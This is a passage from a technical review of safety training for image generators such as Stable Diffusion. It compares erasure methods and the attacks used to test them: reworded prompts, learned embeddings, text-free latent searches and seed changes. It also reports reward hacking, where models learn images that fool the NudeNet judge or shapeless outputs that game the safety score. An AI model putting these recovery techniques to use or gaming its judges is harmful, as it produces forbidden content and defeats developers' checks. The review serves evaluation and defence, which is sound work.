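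The Diffusion-DPO loss also doesn't specify what the model should do with a noisy unsafe image. It rewards any prediction that is wrong enough, in any direction, whereas VisualErase gives the network an exact target that leads to the clothed picture. When the safe and unsafe latents are almost pure noise, they are nearly identical, so learning to denoise the safe one gives some guidance for the unsafe one. In later steps the latents differ more, and the network may turn the unsafe one into clothing, a blur or nonsense.

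### How well DUO works

In early experiments, Park and colleagues found that the anchor in the preference loss didn't protect ordinary images well enough. They added a penalty on change at pure noise:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}} = \|\epsilon_{\text{old}}(x_T) - \epsilon_{\text{new}}(x_T)\|^2$$

where $x_T$ is random noise with no picture in it. At lower noise levels, the latent contains part of an unsafe image, and holding the prediction still there could protect the very content they wanted to remove. (The printed total loss also appears to subtract this penalty, which would encourage change, so anyone rebuilding the method should correct that sign too.)

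The penalty made the most difference at a low $\beta$, where pictures for everyday COCO captions became unrecognisable without it. Adding it kept them plausible, and DUO still blocked about as many attacks.

Park and colleagues trained LoRA adapters outside the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to make the refusal depend less on the prompt. They don't report which text the network received with each training image, and their formulas omit the prompt. This gap matters because in the VisualErase experiments that text largely determined whether an attacker could recover the erased style without a prompt.

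The main tests of DUO used three attacks: Ring-A-Bell, SneakyPrompt and Concept Inversion, which uses the model's weights to learn a new token that stands for the erased content. DUO blocked nearly 90% of attempts to produce nudity under all three, as counted by NudeNet, and changed ordinary images about as little as SPM did, the best of the prompt-based methods in the comparison. DUO also had the best balance between blocking attacks and preserving images in an additional test with UnlearnDiffAtk. All four attacks, however, enter the model through the prompt or its embedding.

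Lowering $\beta$ past a certain point blocked few further attacks and quickly damaged the model. Park and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of 500 against attackers who can only write prompts and 250 against attackers who have the weights.

DUO produced completely corrupted images under Concept Inversion, but not under Ring-A-Bell. Park and colleagues found it hard to block a learned token without pushing the output far from any realistic image. This fits DUO's loss, which makes unsafe images harder to generate but doesn't specify what should replace them. The NudeNet evaluation counts a corrupted image as a successful defence.

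After nudity erasure, the FID on everyday captions was 13.65 at $\beta = 500$ and 13.59 at $\beta = 250$, close to the original model's 13.52. The paper also lists a CLIP score of 19.88 at $\beta = 500$, which is probably a misprint, because the score was 30.84 at $\beta = 250$, a setting that changes the model more, and 30.95 for the original model.

Averages over everyday captions can hide damage to images related to the unsafe content. At $\beta = 250$, DUO's pictures for the prompt "woman" differed from the original model's by 0.55 on LPIPS, compared with 0.20 for "man". DUO's unsafe training images all came from the prompt "naked", which may have produced mostly women.

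DUO blocked violence less completely than nudity, and the choice of $\beta$ mattered more for violence. Halving $\beta$ from 1000 to 500 raised the FID from 13.37 to 18.28, whereas halving it from 500 to 250 for nudity left the FID almost unchanged. A developer who wants to remove more violence can therefore strengthen the training much less before ordinary images get worse.

Park and colleagues also applied DUO to Stable Diffusion 3, a newer transformer, using the same learning rate for every $\beta$. They report that it removed nudity. The FID was 21.26 at $\beta = 500$ and 20.49 at $\beta = 250$, compared with 21.83 for the original model. This is some evidence that image pairs can work beyond the older U-Net design. But Stable Diffusion 3 has no separate cross-attention layers to leave untrained, and they don't specify which layers they trained.

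### Preferences that belong to a prompt

*AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), first released as SafetyDPO, uses the same preference loss differently. A language model rewrites prompts into matching unsafe and safe versions, and the image generator produces an image from each. Training then teaches the generator to prefer the safe image when given the unsafe prompt.

AlignGuard can easily cover many kinds of content because nobody has to collect or edit pictures by hand. It trains a separate LoRA adapter for each category of harm, then merges the adapters by finding which one responds most strongly at each weight.

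But the preference applies only when the prompt is unsafe, so the loss never penalises the model for drawing the unsafe picture from an empty prompt or an innocent description. Although AlignGuard trains on images, it teaches the model how to respond to unsafe prompts. The prompt-only version of VisualErase had the same limitation, and it left Van Gogh's style largely recoverable without text. AlignGuard might do better or worse, but nothing in its preference loss directly prevents the same failure.

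*SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) lists results for AlignGuard under its older name. On I2P prompts, it reports 425 nude body parts for a version built on Stable Diffusion 2.1, compared with 646 for unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 66 for RECE. The comparison is rough because the base models differ, but AlignGuard evidently left a lot of nudity. The paper also gives AlignGuard an overall rate of 19.82% for inappropriate images. That is lower than the rate for each of the five categories listed beside it, so it can't be their average and is best ignored.

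### Training on the model's own images

DUO and AlignGuard train on a fixed set of pairs. As the model changes, it may stop generating images like those in the set and start making mistakes that the set doesn't contain. Online reward training avoids this by generating new images with the current model throughout training.

SafeDiffusion-R1, released in May 2026, works this way on Stable Diffusion 1.4. In the main experiments, the current model generates 16 images for each prompt. They start from the same noise, but the sampler adds a little fresh randomness at each step, so the images differ. A scoring model then rates each image, and an update makes the higher-rated ones more likely.

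The scorer is HPSv2, a model similar to CLIP and trained partly on people's preferences between images. It converts an image and a text into vectors of length one, $z_I$ and $z_T$, whose dot product measures how well the image and text match. To measure safety, Kumar and colleagues average the vectors of five safe phrases, such as "appropriate image", and subtract the average for three explicit phrases. They then scale the result to length one to get a direction $v$ that points from unsafe towards safe.

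If a prompt's vector points away from $v$, training treats the prompt as unsafe and moves its vector before scoring:

$$z_T' = \frac{z_T + \alpha v}{\|z_T + \alpha v\|}, \qquad r = z_I \cdot z_T'$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$. Take a prompt whose dot product with $v$ is −0.2. After the move it is about 0.29, so the vector is now on the safe side, but its similarity to the original prompt is still 0.88. The generator itself continues to receive the original prompt. It earns its reward for drawing something that matches a safer version.

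The denominator is the same for every image of a given prompt, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The ranking depends on $z_I\cdot z_T + 0.5\,z_I\cdot v$, the image's match with the original prompt plus half its own safety score. An image still gets some reward for matching an explicit prompt, so training works only if the safety term outweighs that reward.

The update compares each image only with others from the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each image's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. For example, four images with rewards of 0.10, 0.14, 0.18 and 0.22 would get adjusted scores of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. So the least explicit image in a group can get a positive score even if all of them are explicit, and repeated updates can gradually move the model towards safety.

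To apply these scores, the method treats each denoising step as a random draw from a bell curve centred on the sampler's prediction. It moves the centre towards steps that led to images with positive scores and away from those that led to negative ones. Limits on each update and a penalty on drifting from the earlier model keep the changes small. The method trains 2.4 million weights, in LoRA adapters on all attention layers. A full run takes about 72 GPU hours, whereas VisualErase needed only minutes to remove a painting style.

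Kumar and colleagues trained their main model on about 1,900 nudity prompts and 7,100 harmless ones about the number, colour and position of objects. They then tested it on I2P, whose prompts also cover violence, hate and other harms. They used NudeNet to count body parts and Q16, another image classifier, to classify each image as inappropriate or not. The last column shows a variant trained without the safe phrases.

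| Result on I2P | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | SafeDiffusion-R1 | Without safe phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nude body parts | 646 | 31 | 15 |
| Inappropriate: sexual | 60.2% | 11.60% | 27.18% |
| Inappropriate: shocking | 59.5% | 14.60% | 26.17% |
| Inappropriate: self-harm | 47.9% | 15.86% | 36.83% |
| Inappropriate: violence | 46.3% | 17.33% | 32.01% |
| Inappropriate: hate | 44.2% | 16.02% | 30.74% |
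| Inappropriate: illegal activity | 40.0% | 26.00% | 40.44% |
| Inappropriate: harassment | 37.5% | 25.12% | 39.56% |
| Inappropriate: overall | 48.9% | 18.07% | 33.43% |

The abstract's figures of 15 body parts and 18.07% come from different models. The variant that produced the least nudity did no better than the original on harassment or illegal activity.

The main model's improvement on prompts about other harms is impressive, because none of its unsafe training prompts targeted them. Kumar and colleagues present this as generalisation from nudity, but some of the improvement on violence probably comes from the safe phrases. Two of the five rule out violence, gore or weapons, so the reward favoured non-violent images from the start.

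The results also held across all nine samplers that Kumar and colleagues tried, with unsafe scores close to zero on about 2,250 nudity prompts. This is useful for a published model, whose users can choose their own sampler. But the study included no attacks designed to defeat the training, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform against a determined attacker.

Results on image quality were mixed. FID on everyday captions worsened from 37.35 to 52.28, which Kumar and colleagues attribute mainly to training on generated images. Accuracy on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the right objects in the right arrangement, improved from 42.08% to 47.83%. But the 7,100 harmless training prompts closely resemble that test, and training on nudity prompts alone raised accuracy to only 44.12%.

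SafeDiffusion-R1 depends on text at almost every stage. All of its training images come from written prompts, its adapters include the cross-attention layers, and phrases define what counts as safe. Even the decision to apply the safety term depends on the prompt. If an innocent-looking prompt produced a nude picture during training, the formula would reward it for matching the prompt without considering the nudity. (The paper's pseudocode applies the safety term to every prompt, which would close this gap.)

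### Steering a frozen generator

Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, leave the image generator unchanged and use rewards to train a small separate network, called a policy, that sets how strongly to intervene during image generation. The policy has about 0.8 million weights for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Every five steps, their system estimates the clean image and a small classifier, the probe, gives it an unsafe score. The policy receives this score and some statistics about the latent and the predicted noise, and chooses a strength $a$ between 0 and 1. To apply it, the system needs three noise predictions: one for the empty prompt, one for the user's prompt and one for a prompt that names unsafe content. Let $\Delta_c$ be the difference that the user's prompt makes to the empty-prompt prediction, and $\Delta_u$ the difference that the unsafe prompt makes.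 Wherever the two differences have the same sign and $\Delta_u$ isn't negligible, the system subtracts part of their overlap:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{base}} - 3a\,d, \qquad |d| = \min(|\Delta_c|, |\Delta_u|)$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{base}}$ is the ordinary guided prediction and $d$ has the same sign as the two differences. Elsewhere $d$ is zero.

During training, the policy receives a reward at each intervention if the unsafe score falls, minus a penalty for intervening strongly or moving far from the image's original path. It receives a further reward for the finished image looking good, matching the prompt and being safe. The rewards at each step matter because a single reward at the end doesn't show which intervention helped. When Han and Lee removed them, the rate of unsafe images from ordinary I2P prompts rose from 19% to 31%.

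The ordinary prediction contains 7.5 times $\Delta_c$, and the policy can subtract at most 3 times $\Delta_c$, so it can weaken the prompt's push towards unsafe content by up to 40% but can't reverse it. At full strength, this is like lowering the guidance scale from 7.5 to 4.5 in those places. With an empty prompt, $\Delta_c$ is zero everywhere, so $d$ is zero and the policy has no effect. The probe could recognise an unsafe picture that started from a chosen latent, but the policy couldn't change it.

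The intervention is mild, so its reported effect is a little surprising. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it lowered the rate of unsafe images from 41% to 21% for ordinary I2P prompts (19% in the experiment above) and from 49% to 17% for prompts that attack programs had modified. The rates with SAFREE, the embedding filter, were 21% and 20%. On Stable Diffusion 3, the rates for modified prompts were 19% with the policy and 23% with SAFREE.

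The policy had a clearer advantage in a test where the attacker changed both the prompt and the latent partway through generation. When the attacker made the change halfway through, 72% of the original model's images were unsafe, compared with 68% for SAFREE and 33% for the policy. With a later change, the policy's rate rose to 48%, because fewer steps remained to correct the image. Only someone who controls the sampler can make such changes, and that person could also switch the policy off.

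### When the judge is wrong

Reward training steers a generator towards images that score well, and an unsafe image can score very well if the judge misses it. *ShieldDiff* (2024), an early reward method that hadn't been peer-reviewed, rewards an image for matching its prompt and penalises nudity that NudeNet detects. If NudeNet misses the nudity in an image, the image could still be rewarded for matching its prompt.

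Suppose someone asks for a nude, and a naked figure scores 0.30 for matching the prompt while a clothed one scores 0.24. If 0.50 is subtracted whenever NudeNet detects nudity, a naked figure that it detects scores −0.20, below the clothed one. But a naked figure that NudeNet misses keeps its 0.30, the highest score of the three. Training can therefore push the model towards such images, even if the original model seldom drew them.

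*ShieldDiff* reports that NudeNet found no nudity in 97.8% of images generated from sexual I2P prompts. NudeNet was also used in the training reward, so this figure doesn't show whether the model learned to draw clothes or to draw nudity that NudeNet misses. The paper calls its method "text-agnostic" because the reward depends on the finished image, but part of that reward measures how well the image matches the prompt.

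A model can also exploit a judge by producing images that are safe but useless. Kumar and colleagues found this when comparing several rewards. One penalised images for matching descriptions of nudity. Two others rewarded matches with harmless prompts and discouraged matches with unsafe ones, and one of these added a fixed penalty that could be triggered by the output of LLaVA, a vision-language model. The unsafe score is a NudeNet average on nudity prompts, and the FID figures come from a different test than those above.

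| Reward | Unsafe score | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.99 | 90.91 | 27.07 |
| Penalty for matching unsafe text | 0.018 | 167.49 | 23.31 |
| Reward for harmless text, penalty for unsafe text | 0.246 | 99.59 | 28.76 |
| The same, plus LLaVA penalty | 0.151 | 103.40 | 28.44 |
| SafeDiffusion-R1 | 0.002 | 98.52 | 28.74 |

The penalty alone nearly eliminated detected nudity, but the model learned to produce shapeless images that matched no text. This method would rank second in the table if the safety score were the only measure. *ShieldDiff* had a milder version of the problem. Without the reward for matching the prompt, its images lost quality and followed their prompts less closely.

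More detailed safety phrases can also reduce accuracy. When Kumar and colleagues defined safety with a longer and more varied set of phrases, GenEval accuracy fell sharply to 10.8%. The safe phrases in that set included food photographs, cute animals and simple, clean compositions. The reward may have pushed the model to generate pictures like these regardless of the prompt.

A judge not used in training can reveal some of these problems. Han and Lee trained their probe to imitate NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service, then rescored the final images with Q16. By Q16's scores, the policy reduced unsafe images from 43% to 20% for ordinary prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so it hadn't merely learned to exploit errors in the training judges. SafeDiffusion-R1 also uses different judges for training and testing, though HPSv2 and Q16 both build on CLIP and may share some of its weaknesses.

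Han and Lee also checked whether the policy had steered images towards unsafe content that the probe misses. On images from the frozen generator alone, the probe missed 4% of the unsafe cases that its teachers had flagged. With the policy active, the rate rose slightly to 6%, but a deliberate attack on the whole system raised it to 17%. Han and Lee acknowledge that the check can't find unsafe content that both teachers miss.

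DUO is less exposed to this kind of exploitation because it uses NudeNet only to approve the training pairs before training begins, so training doesn't reward images that fool the detector. A person can also inspect all 256 pairs in advance. Reward training keeps generating new images, too many for anyone to inspect, but checking a few dozen at regular intervals would still have revealed the shapeless pictures long before the run ended.

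## Testing whether the refusal depends on the prompt

A tester can vary both the prompt and the random noise to look for forbidden content that training failed to remove. *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attackers who can only type prompts into an online service from those who have downloaded the weights. The first group can make only two of the changes described below, rewording a prompt and repeating it.

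### What a tester can change

The simplest test uses ordinary unsafe prompts, such as those in I2P. A model that passes will refuse similarly worded requests but may fail on others. *Detect-and-Guide* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) warns of a "blacklist shortcut", in which a model trained on hand-made data becomes unreliable when a harmless-looking prompt evokes unsafe content. The test set should therefore include prompts with no explicit words.

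A tester can also reword the prompts automatically. PEZ, MMA and Ring-A-Bell do this without access to the model's internals, which P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk need. A model passes if the program finds no prompt that produces unsafe content in the attempts it has, though a better program might find one.

Someone with the model's weights can bypass the prompt and give the U-Net an embedding directly. One such attack, CCE, learns an embedding that represents the erased concept. It can reach inputs that no typed prompt would produce, so resisting it is generally stronger evidence than resisting a prompt attack. But the embedding still enters through the cross-attention layers, so a model that resists CCE may still generate the content when text plays no part.

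The tester can instead keep the prompt and change the noise. The mildest test is to repeat the request with different seeds (the numbers that determine the random noise). In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) let the original model, which can still draw the concept, perform the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps before the erased model finishes the picture. In another test, they add extra noise after each step, which gives the image more chances to drift towards the concept.

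Finally, the tester can leave the prompt empty. *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes a picture of the erased concept and searches for starting noise from which the erased model redraws that picture. The model passes if the search finds no such noise for the pictures supplied.

A text-free test can't replace prompt-based tests, because some models resist it better than they resist prompts. In the TINA+ experiments, the prompt-based attack UnlearnDiffAtk recovered parachutes in every case from a model trained to erase them with Forget-Me-Not, a method that weakens the model's attention to a concept's words. TINA+, which uses no text, succeeded in 94% of cases.

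### Seven attacks on nudity erasure

The VisualErase paper contains the broadest comparison of these tests. Xiang and colleagues used six text or embedding attacks and TINA+ against Stable Diffusion 1.4 and several erased versions of it. The table gives the percentage of cases in which their judge, built on a vision-language model, found recognisable explicit nudity.

| Test | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | FMN | ESD | UCE | RECE | AdvUnlearn | SalUn | STEREO | VisualErase |
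|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 35.6 | 33.9 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PEZ | 31.4 | 30.5 | 0.8 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MMA | 34.8 | 31.1 | 0.7 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 70.5 | 69.5 | 20.0 | 8.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| P4D | 40.7 | 38.0 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 39.8 | 38.7 | 5.6 | 7.7 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
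| CCE | 3.5 | 15.5 | 46.5 | 14.8 | 21.8 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| TINA+ (no text) | 42.4 | 44.9 | 39.0 | 41.5 | 41.5 | 44.9 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 0.0 |

AdvUnlearn and STEREO, which both train on hard prompts, stop nearly every prompt attack, but TINA+ recovers nudity from them about as often as from the original model. It succeeds in 47.5% of cases on STEREO and 42.4% on the original model. The original model's rate is probably that low because many of the supplied pictures aren't explicit by this judge's standard, so STEREO's rate doesn't mean that half the nudity survived. The percentages fit a test of 118 cases, which would make the difference 56 cases against 50, and that could easily be chance.

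The scoring can also raise the original model's number. In the P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk and TINA+ rows, a case counts as a success if either the attack or the ordinary prompt produced nudity, so some of the original model's 42.4% may come from ordinary prompts. STEREO produced no nudity from ordinary prompts, so its 47.5% should come entirely from the text-free attack.

The same pattern appears for other concepts. After STEREO erased Taylor Swift, all six text and embedding attacks failed, but TINA+ recovered her face in 94% of cases. With VisualErase, the rate was 6%. For Van Gogh's style, TINA+ succeeded against STEREO in 46% of cases and against VisualErase in none.

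These results are the best evidence so far that training on image pairs, with and without the prompt, can do something that prompt-based erasure doesn't. A good result on a text-free test designed by someone else would be more convincing, though, because five of VisualErase's six authors also wrote the TINA+ paper, which appeared two months earlier. They didn't train on the attack's outputs, but VisualErase trains the model to turn noised unsafe pictures into safe ones under an empty prompt, which is very close to what TINA+ measures. TINA+ reports that the weakness extends to other architectures, but VisualErase has results only on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022.

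In the CCE row, the attack oddly succeeds less often against a model with no protection (3.5%) than against ESD (46.5%). NudeNet's scores show the same reversal (32.4% and 74.7%), so the choice of judge doesn't explain it. Perhaps the attack's settings suit erased models better, or the attack learned a poor embedding for the original model. Either way, VisualErase's 0% under CCE is weak evidence that it blocks nudity, because the rate for the unprotected model is nearly as low. The comparison is more useful for Van Gogh's style, where CCE succeeds in 60% of cases against the original model and none against VisualErase.

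The P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk rows have a smaller mismatch. The percentages for the original model and VisualErase are consistent with a total of 118 cases, while those for the other methods are consistent with 142. This wouldn't matter much for gaps of 30 points, but it is another reason not to rank methods that differ by one or two points.

### How much a score of zero proves

An attack that fails every time may still have a real chance of success. If its true success rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the probability of no successes in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate still compatible with this result at 95% confidence makes that probability 5%:

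$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The Van Gogh test has 50 cases, which gives $p_{\max} = 5.8\%$. The 118 nudity cases give 2.5%. Claiming a rate below 1% would require 299 cases with no successes, and claiming a rate below 0.1% would require about 3,000.

Rates of this size matter if an attacker can keep trying. At 5.8% per attempt, 20 independent attempts would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. Zero in 50 shows a large improvement over STEREO's 23 in 50, but it can't establish that recovery is impossible.

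The calculation also assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases that matter. The Van Gogh cases all come from one set of art prompts, so they may resemble each other more than real requests do. And the limit applies only to the attack as the researchers ran it. A stronger search could succeed much more often on the same pictures.

### Does redrawing a picture prove that the model remembers it?

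Xiang and colleagues interpret text-free recovery as evidence that the erased model still contains visual knowledge of the concept. However, the tester supplies the starting latent, which has as many numbers as the latent of the finished image and so could encode much of the picture itself. The network might then be reconstructing that picture without containing any knowledge of nudity or Van Gogh.

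TINA+ reports strong evidence for this objection from a test of the same team's earlier method. Applied to an untrained U-Net with random weights, the method still reproduced photographs of Taylor Swift well enough for her to be recognised. The same attack's success against an erased model therefore can't by itself prove that the model retains her face.

They noticed that the latents in these false recoveries had the wrong size. When ordinary noise is mixed into a latent $z$ with $D$ numbers, the expected squared length of the mixture is

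$$\mathbb{E}\,\|z_t\|^2 = \alpha_t^2\,\|z\|^2 + \sigma_t^2\,D$$

In practice $D$ is larger than $\|z\|^2$, so the squared length should grow as noise replaces the picture, but in the random network it shrank. TINA+ therefore adds a penalty when the squared length falls more than ten standard deviations below its expected value. With this penalty, a celebrity detector no longer recognised Taylor Swift in the random network's pictures in the three examples of her the paper illustrates. The penalty hardly changed anything in the trained Stable Diffusion model, because its latents already had a plausible length.

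This correction makes the test much more credible, but it is loose, because a latent can have the right overall length and still look nothing like random noise. A random network is also an easy case to rule out, because it hasn't been trained on any images. A harder control would be a good image generator trained without the erased concept. Such a model might still reproduce a Van Gogh from what it had learned about colours and brushstrokes in general. If it did, recovering one from an erased model would be weak evidence that the training had failed to remove Van Gogh in particular.

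Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, cut a picture of a church into patches, shuffled them, and used a model with "church" erased to reconstruct the shuffled picture. They then put the patches of the result back in order. A classifier's score for "church" dropped from 0.99 to about 0.0001, but the picture's CLIP similarity to the word fell by only 10%. The model had presumably not learned what shuffled churches look like, so it can evidently reconstruct some pictures that it has no particular memory of.

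Rusanovsky and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the method seem too powerful for its purpose. They answer that the shuffled church needed less probable starting noise and came out less faithfully. By contrast, *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main results as showing that the noise that recovers erased concepts can be about as probable as ordinary noise. This suggests that comparing how easily a model redraws different pictures is more informative than testing whether it can redraw one at all.

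However, checking probability alone would miss noise that is far too small, as in the random network. The most probable latent under the standard bell-curve distribution is all zeros, although random sampling almost never produces anything close to it, so such noise would look unusually probable. A tester also needs to check the latent's length.

VisualErase's low recovery rates show that a working image generator doesn't automatically redraw whatever it receives. But they don't settle the dispute, because VisualErase learned to turn noised unsafe pictures into something else. The text-free test gives the same result whether the model has lost its knowledge of unsafe content or has only learned to avoid drawing it, which further training could undo.

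### Disrupted guidance and reduced likelihood

Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways that erasing a concept from a model may work. Erasure may disrupt the model's guidance, so that a prompt no longer leads to the concept although the model can still draw it. Or it may make the model unlikely to draw the concept whatever the input. A method of the first kind should fail when a tester finds another route to the concept, while a method of the second kind should withstand many different tests.

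They compared methods on ten objects and three painting styles. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier still recognised the erased concept. "Gradient ascent" trains the model directly to make the concept less likely, and the learned-embedding attack works like CCE.

| Method | Learned embedding | UnlearnDiffAtk | Original model draws 5 steps | Original model draws 10 steps | Extra noise |
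|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 |
| RECE | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 |
| ESD-u | 31.8 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 |
| STEREO | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 |

UCE and ESD-u behave like methods that disrupt guidance, while gradient ascent behaves like a method that reduces likelihood. RECE looks fairly strong against UnlearnDiffAtk but weak against three of the other tests. STEREO is harder to classify because it resists prompts, learned embeddings and extra noise, but completes the concept in about a fifth of cases when it takes over after the original model has run ten steps.

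This may help explain STEREO's high recovery rate under TINA+. On four of the same objects, TINA+ succeeded against STEREO in 66% to 80% of cases, far more often than the half-finished pictures did. The tests differ in several ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, a starting latent fitted to one picture supplies more information than ten steps of drawing, which could account for some of the extra recovery.

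The two categories are an imperfect guide to what information a model retains. A method can make a model unlikely to generate a concept by damaging the model generally, and gradient ascent and STEREO did the most harm to unrelated concepts in this comparison. Lu and colleagues also found cases where adding noise brought back a church that both optimised attacks had failed to recover. They recommend using several tests, which seems right given how often the results disagree.

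A person who already has an unsafe picture gains little from making a model redraw it. Text-free recovery matters more as a warning that there may be an easier way to get unsafe pictures from the model, or that a small amount of retraining could bring the concept back. A developer who runs an online service can reasonably worry less about it than one who publishes the model's weights.

### When the same prompt gets different noise

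In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (September 2026), Koma and colleagues found that even without an attack, erased nudity often returned when they repeated a prompt with different random noise. They generated one image for each of 200 nudity prompts with the benchmark's fixed seed, then 20 images for each with other seeds. Among prompts that had passed with the fixed seed, they counted how many of the later images failed.

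| Method | Failures in 200 images, fixed seed | Failures in 4,000 images, 20 seeds | Failure rate for prompts that first passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 169 | 3,408 | 70% |
| FMN | 152 | 3,245 | 55% |
| UCE | 71 | 1,339 | 25% |
| EAP | 65 | 1,142 | 25% |
| Receler | 39 | 693 | 12% |
| ESD | 28 | 510 | 7% |
| ACE | 28 | 491 | 4% |
| SalUn | 4 | 88 | 1% |

(EAP combines erasure with extra protection for other concepts, and ACE trains both the prompted and the empty-prompt predictions.)

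Koma and colleagues call this a "safety illusion", which is partly fair, because a developer who sees one safe image for a prompt can't conclude that the prompt is safe. But the fixed seed gave a good estimate of the overall failure rate. For ESD, the estimate was 14.0%, compared with 12.75% across 20 seeds. The most striking figure, 55%, is for FMN, which had barely erased nudity.

Failures also seem to be concentrated in certain prompts. A 7% failure rate among ESD's 172 passing prompts is roughly 240 images. If these images are part of the same set of 4,000, the other 270 or so failures came from only 28 prompts, which would have failed about half the time. Repeating the test with several seeds therefore helps find both the prompts that fail regularly and the occasional failures elsewhere.

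Koma and colleagues trace the problem to the noise that erasure methods use in training. Only some starting noise leads to nudity, so when a method picks its noise at random, many of its updates go to images that are already safe. Their remedy, Adaptive Noise Sampling, generates 20 images for a prompt and has a classifier give each one a score $a_i$ between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to contain the concept. Training then uses only the four highest-scoring images, and multiplies the erasure loss for each by

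$$w_i = \frac{a_i}{\bar a + \gamma}$$

where $\bar a$ is the average score of all 20 and $\gamma$ is 0.0001. If the average is 0.1, an image with a score of 0.8 gets a weight of almost 8. The small constant matters near the end of training, when every score may be close to zero. If the average is 0.00001, an image that scores twice the average gets a weight of about 0.18. Without the constant its weight would be 2, and training would keep pushing hard on images that are practically safe.

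Adding this to four methods reduced the failures in 4,000 images considerably:

| Method | Failures before | Failures after | Return rate before | Return rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 510 | 201 | 7% | 2% |
| ACE | 491 | 60 | 4% | 0.5% |
| EAP | 1,142 | 638 | 25% | 10% |
| Receler | 693 | 326 | 12% | 6% |

The remedy reduced the return rate by an average of 67.2%. Koma and colleagues also report fewer failures on Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev, and lower success rates for the Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk attacks. But for objects, erasure was already nearly complete, and the remedy made it slightly worse for three of the four methods. With Receler, for example, a classifier recognised the erased object in 0.7% of images, up from 0.1%.

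The remedy works only with methods that train in steps, so it can't improve UCE, which calculates its new weights directly. It also leaves some failures, and Koma and colleagues don't claim that it prevents failures on rare noise that their samples missed. But changing the seed is easy, so every test of a refusal should do it, even if a service lets users change only the prompt.

### Checking the judge

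The choice of judge can change these rates a lot. VisualErase (Xiang et al.) also scored the nudity tests with NudeNet.

| Method | UnlearnDiffAtk, NudeNet | UnlearnDiffAtk, own judge | TINA+, NudeNet | TINA+, own judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100% | 39.8% | 100% | 42.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 23.2% | 0.7% | 92.4% | 44.9% |
| SalUn | 13.4% | 0.0% | 73.7% | 47.5% |
| STEREO | 25.4% | 0.0% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
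| VisualErase | 30.5% | 0.0% | 19.5% | 0.0% |

VisualErase is the weakest of the four erasure methods against UnlearnDiffAtk by NudeNet's count, but among the best by the other judge's. It leads the text-free test by both counts, so that result is more trustworthy than the comparison of prompt attacks.

NudeNet flagged 36 of VisualErase's 118 cases under UnlearnDiffAtk, and the other judge flagged none. The flagged images that Xiang and colleagues show include censor-like blurs, bare male chests, clothed people, suits of armour and puppets. A model that refuses by producing a blur can therefore still be marked as having generated nudity.

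The replacement judge combines two answers from LlavaGuard, a vision-language model, with a score from NudeNet. One answer is about visible anatomy, and the other is about whether the whole picture is a nude. Both answers must be sufficiently positive, and either the anatomy answer must have very high confidence or the NudeNet score must be at least 0.70. The judge's inputs don't include which model or attack produced the image.

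Xiang and colleagues set the detector's thresholds on 83 images with clear labels. It found 15 of the 19 explicit images and raised no false alarms on the other 64. They accepted the missed images because they wanted every success they counted to be real. That choice is debatable for a safety test, because missed nudity usually worries a developer more than a false alarm does.

The judge may also miss more explicit images than the 21% it missed in this sample. With only 19 explicit images, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 94%, and the researchers tuned the thresholds on the same images they used to measure it. If the judge does detect 79% of explicit images, the upper limit for VisualErase's text-free recovery rises from 2.5% to about 3.2%. It would rise further if the judge missed a larger share of the explicit images that VisualErase produces.

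Other judges have similar faults. In the Taylor Swift test, a celebrity detector counted eight successes across three prompt attacks on VisualErase, but Xiang and colleagues looked at all eight pictures and found no recognisable likeness. They don't describe the same check for the three successes under TINA+. They gave no success rates for erasing tench because they noticed that an image classifier often gave that label to fishing scenes and generic fish. The TINA+ paper gives rates for tench based on a classifier trained on the same collection of images, so these may be too high.

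A developer can check a judge by having people label a random sample of images without knowing which model made them. The sample should include blurred and partly covered pictures from the erased model, since a judge that is accurate on ordinary photographs may be less accurate on those. It should also include images the judge didn't flag, because checking only flagged images can't reveal what it missed. The developer should test any thresholds on images that weren't used to set them.

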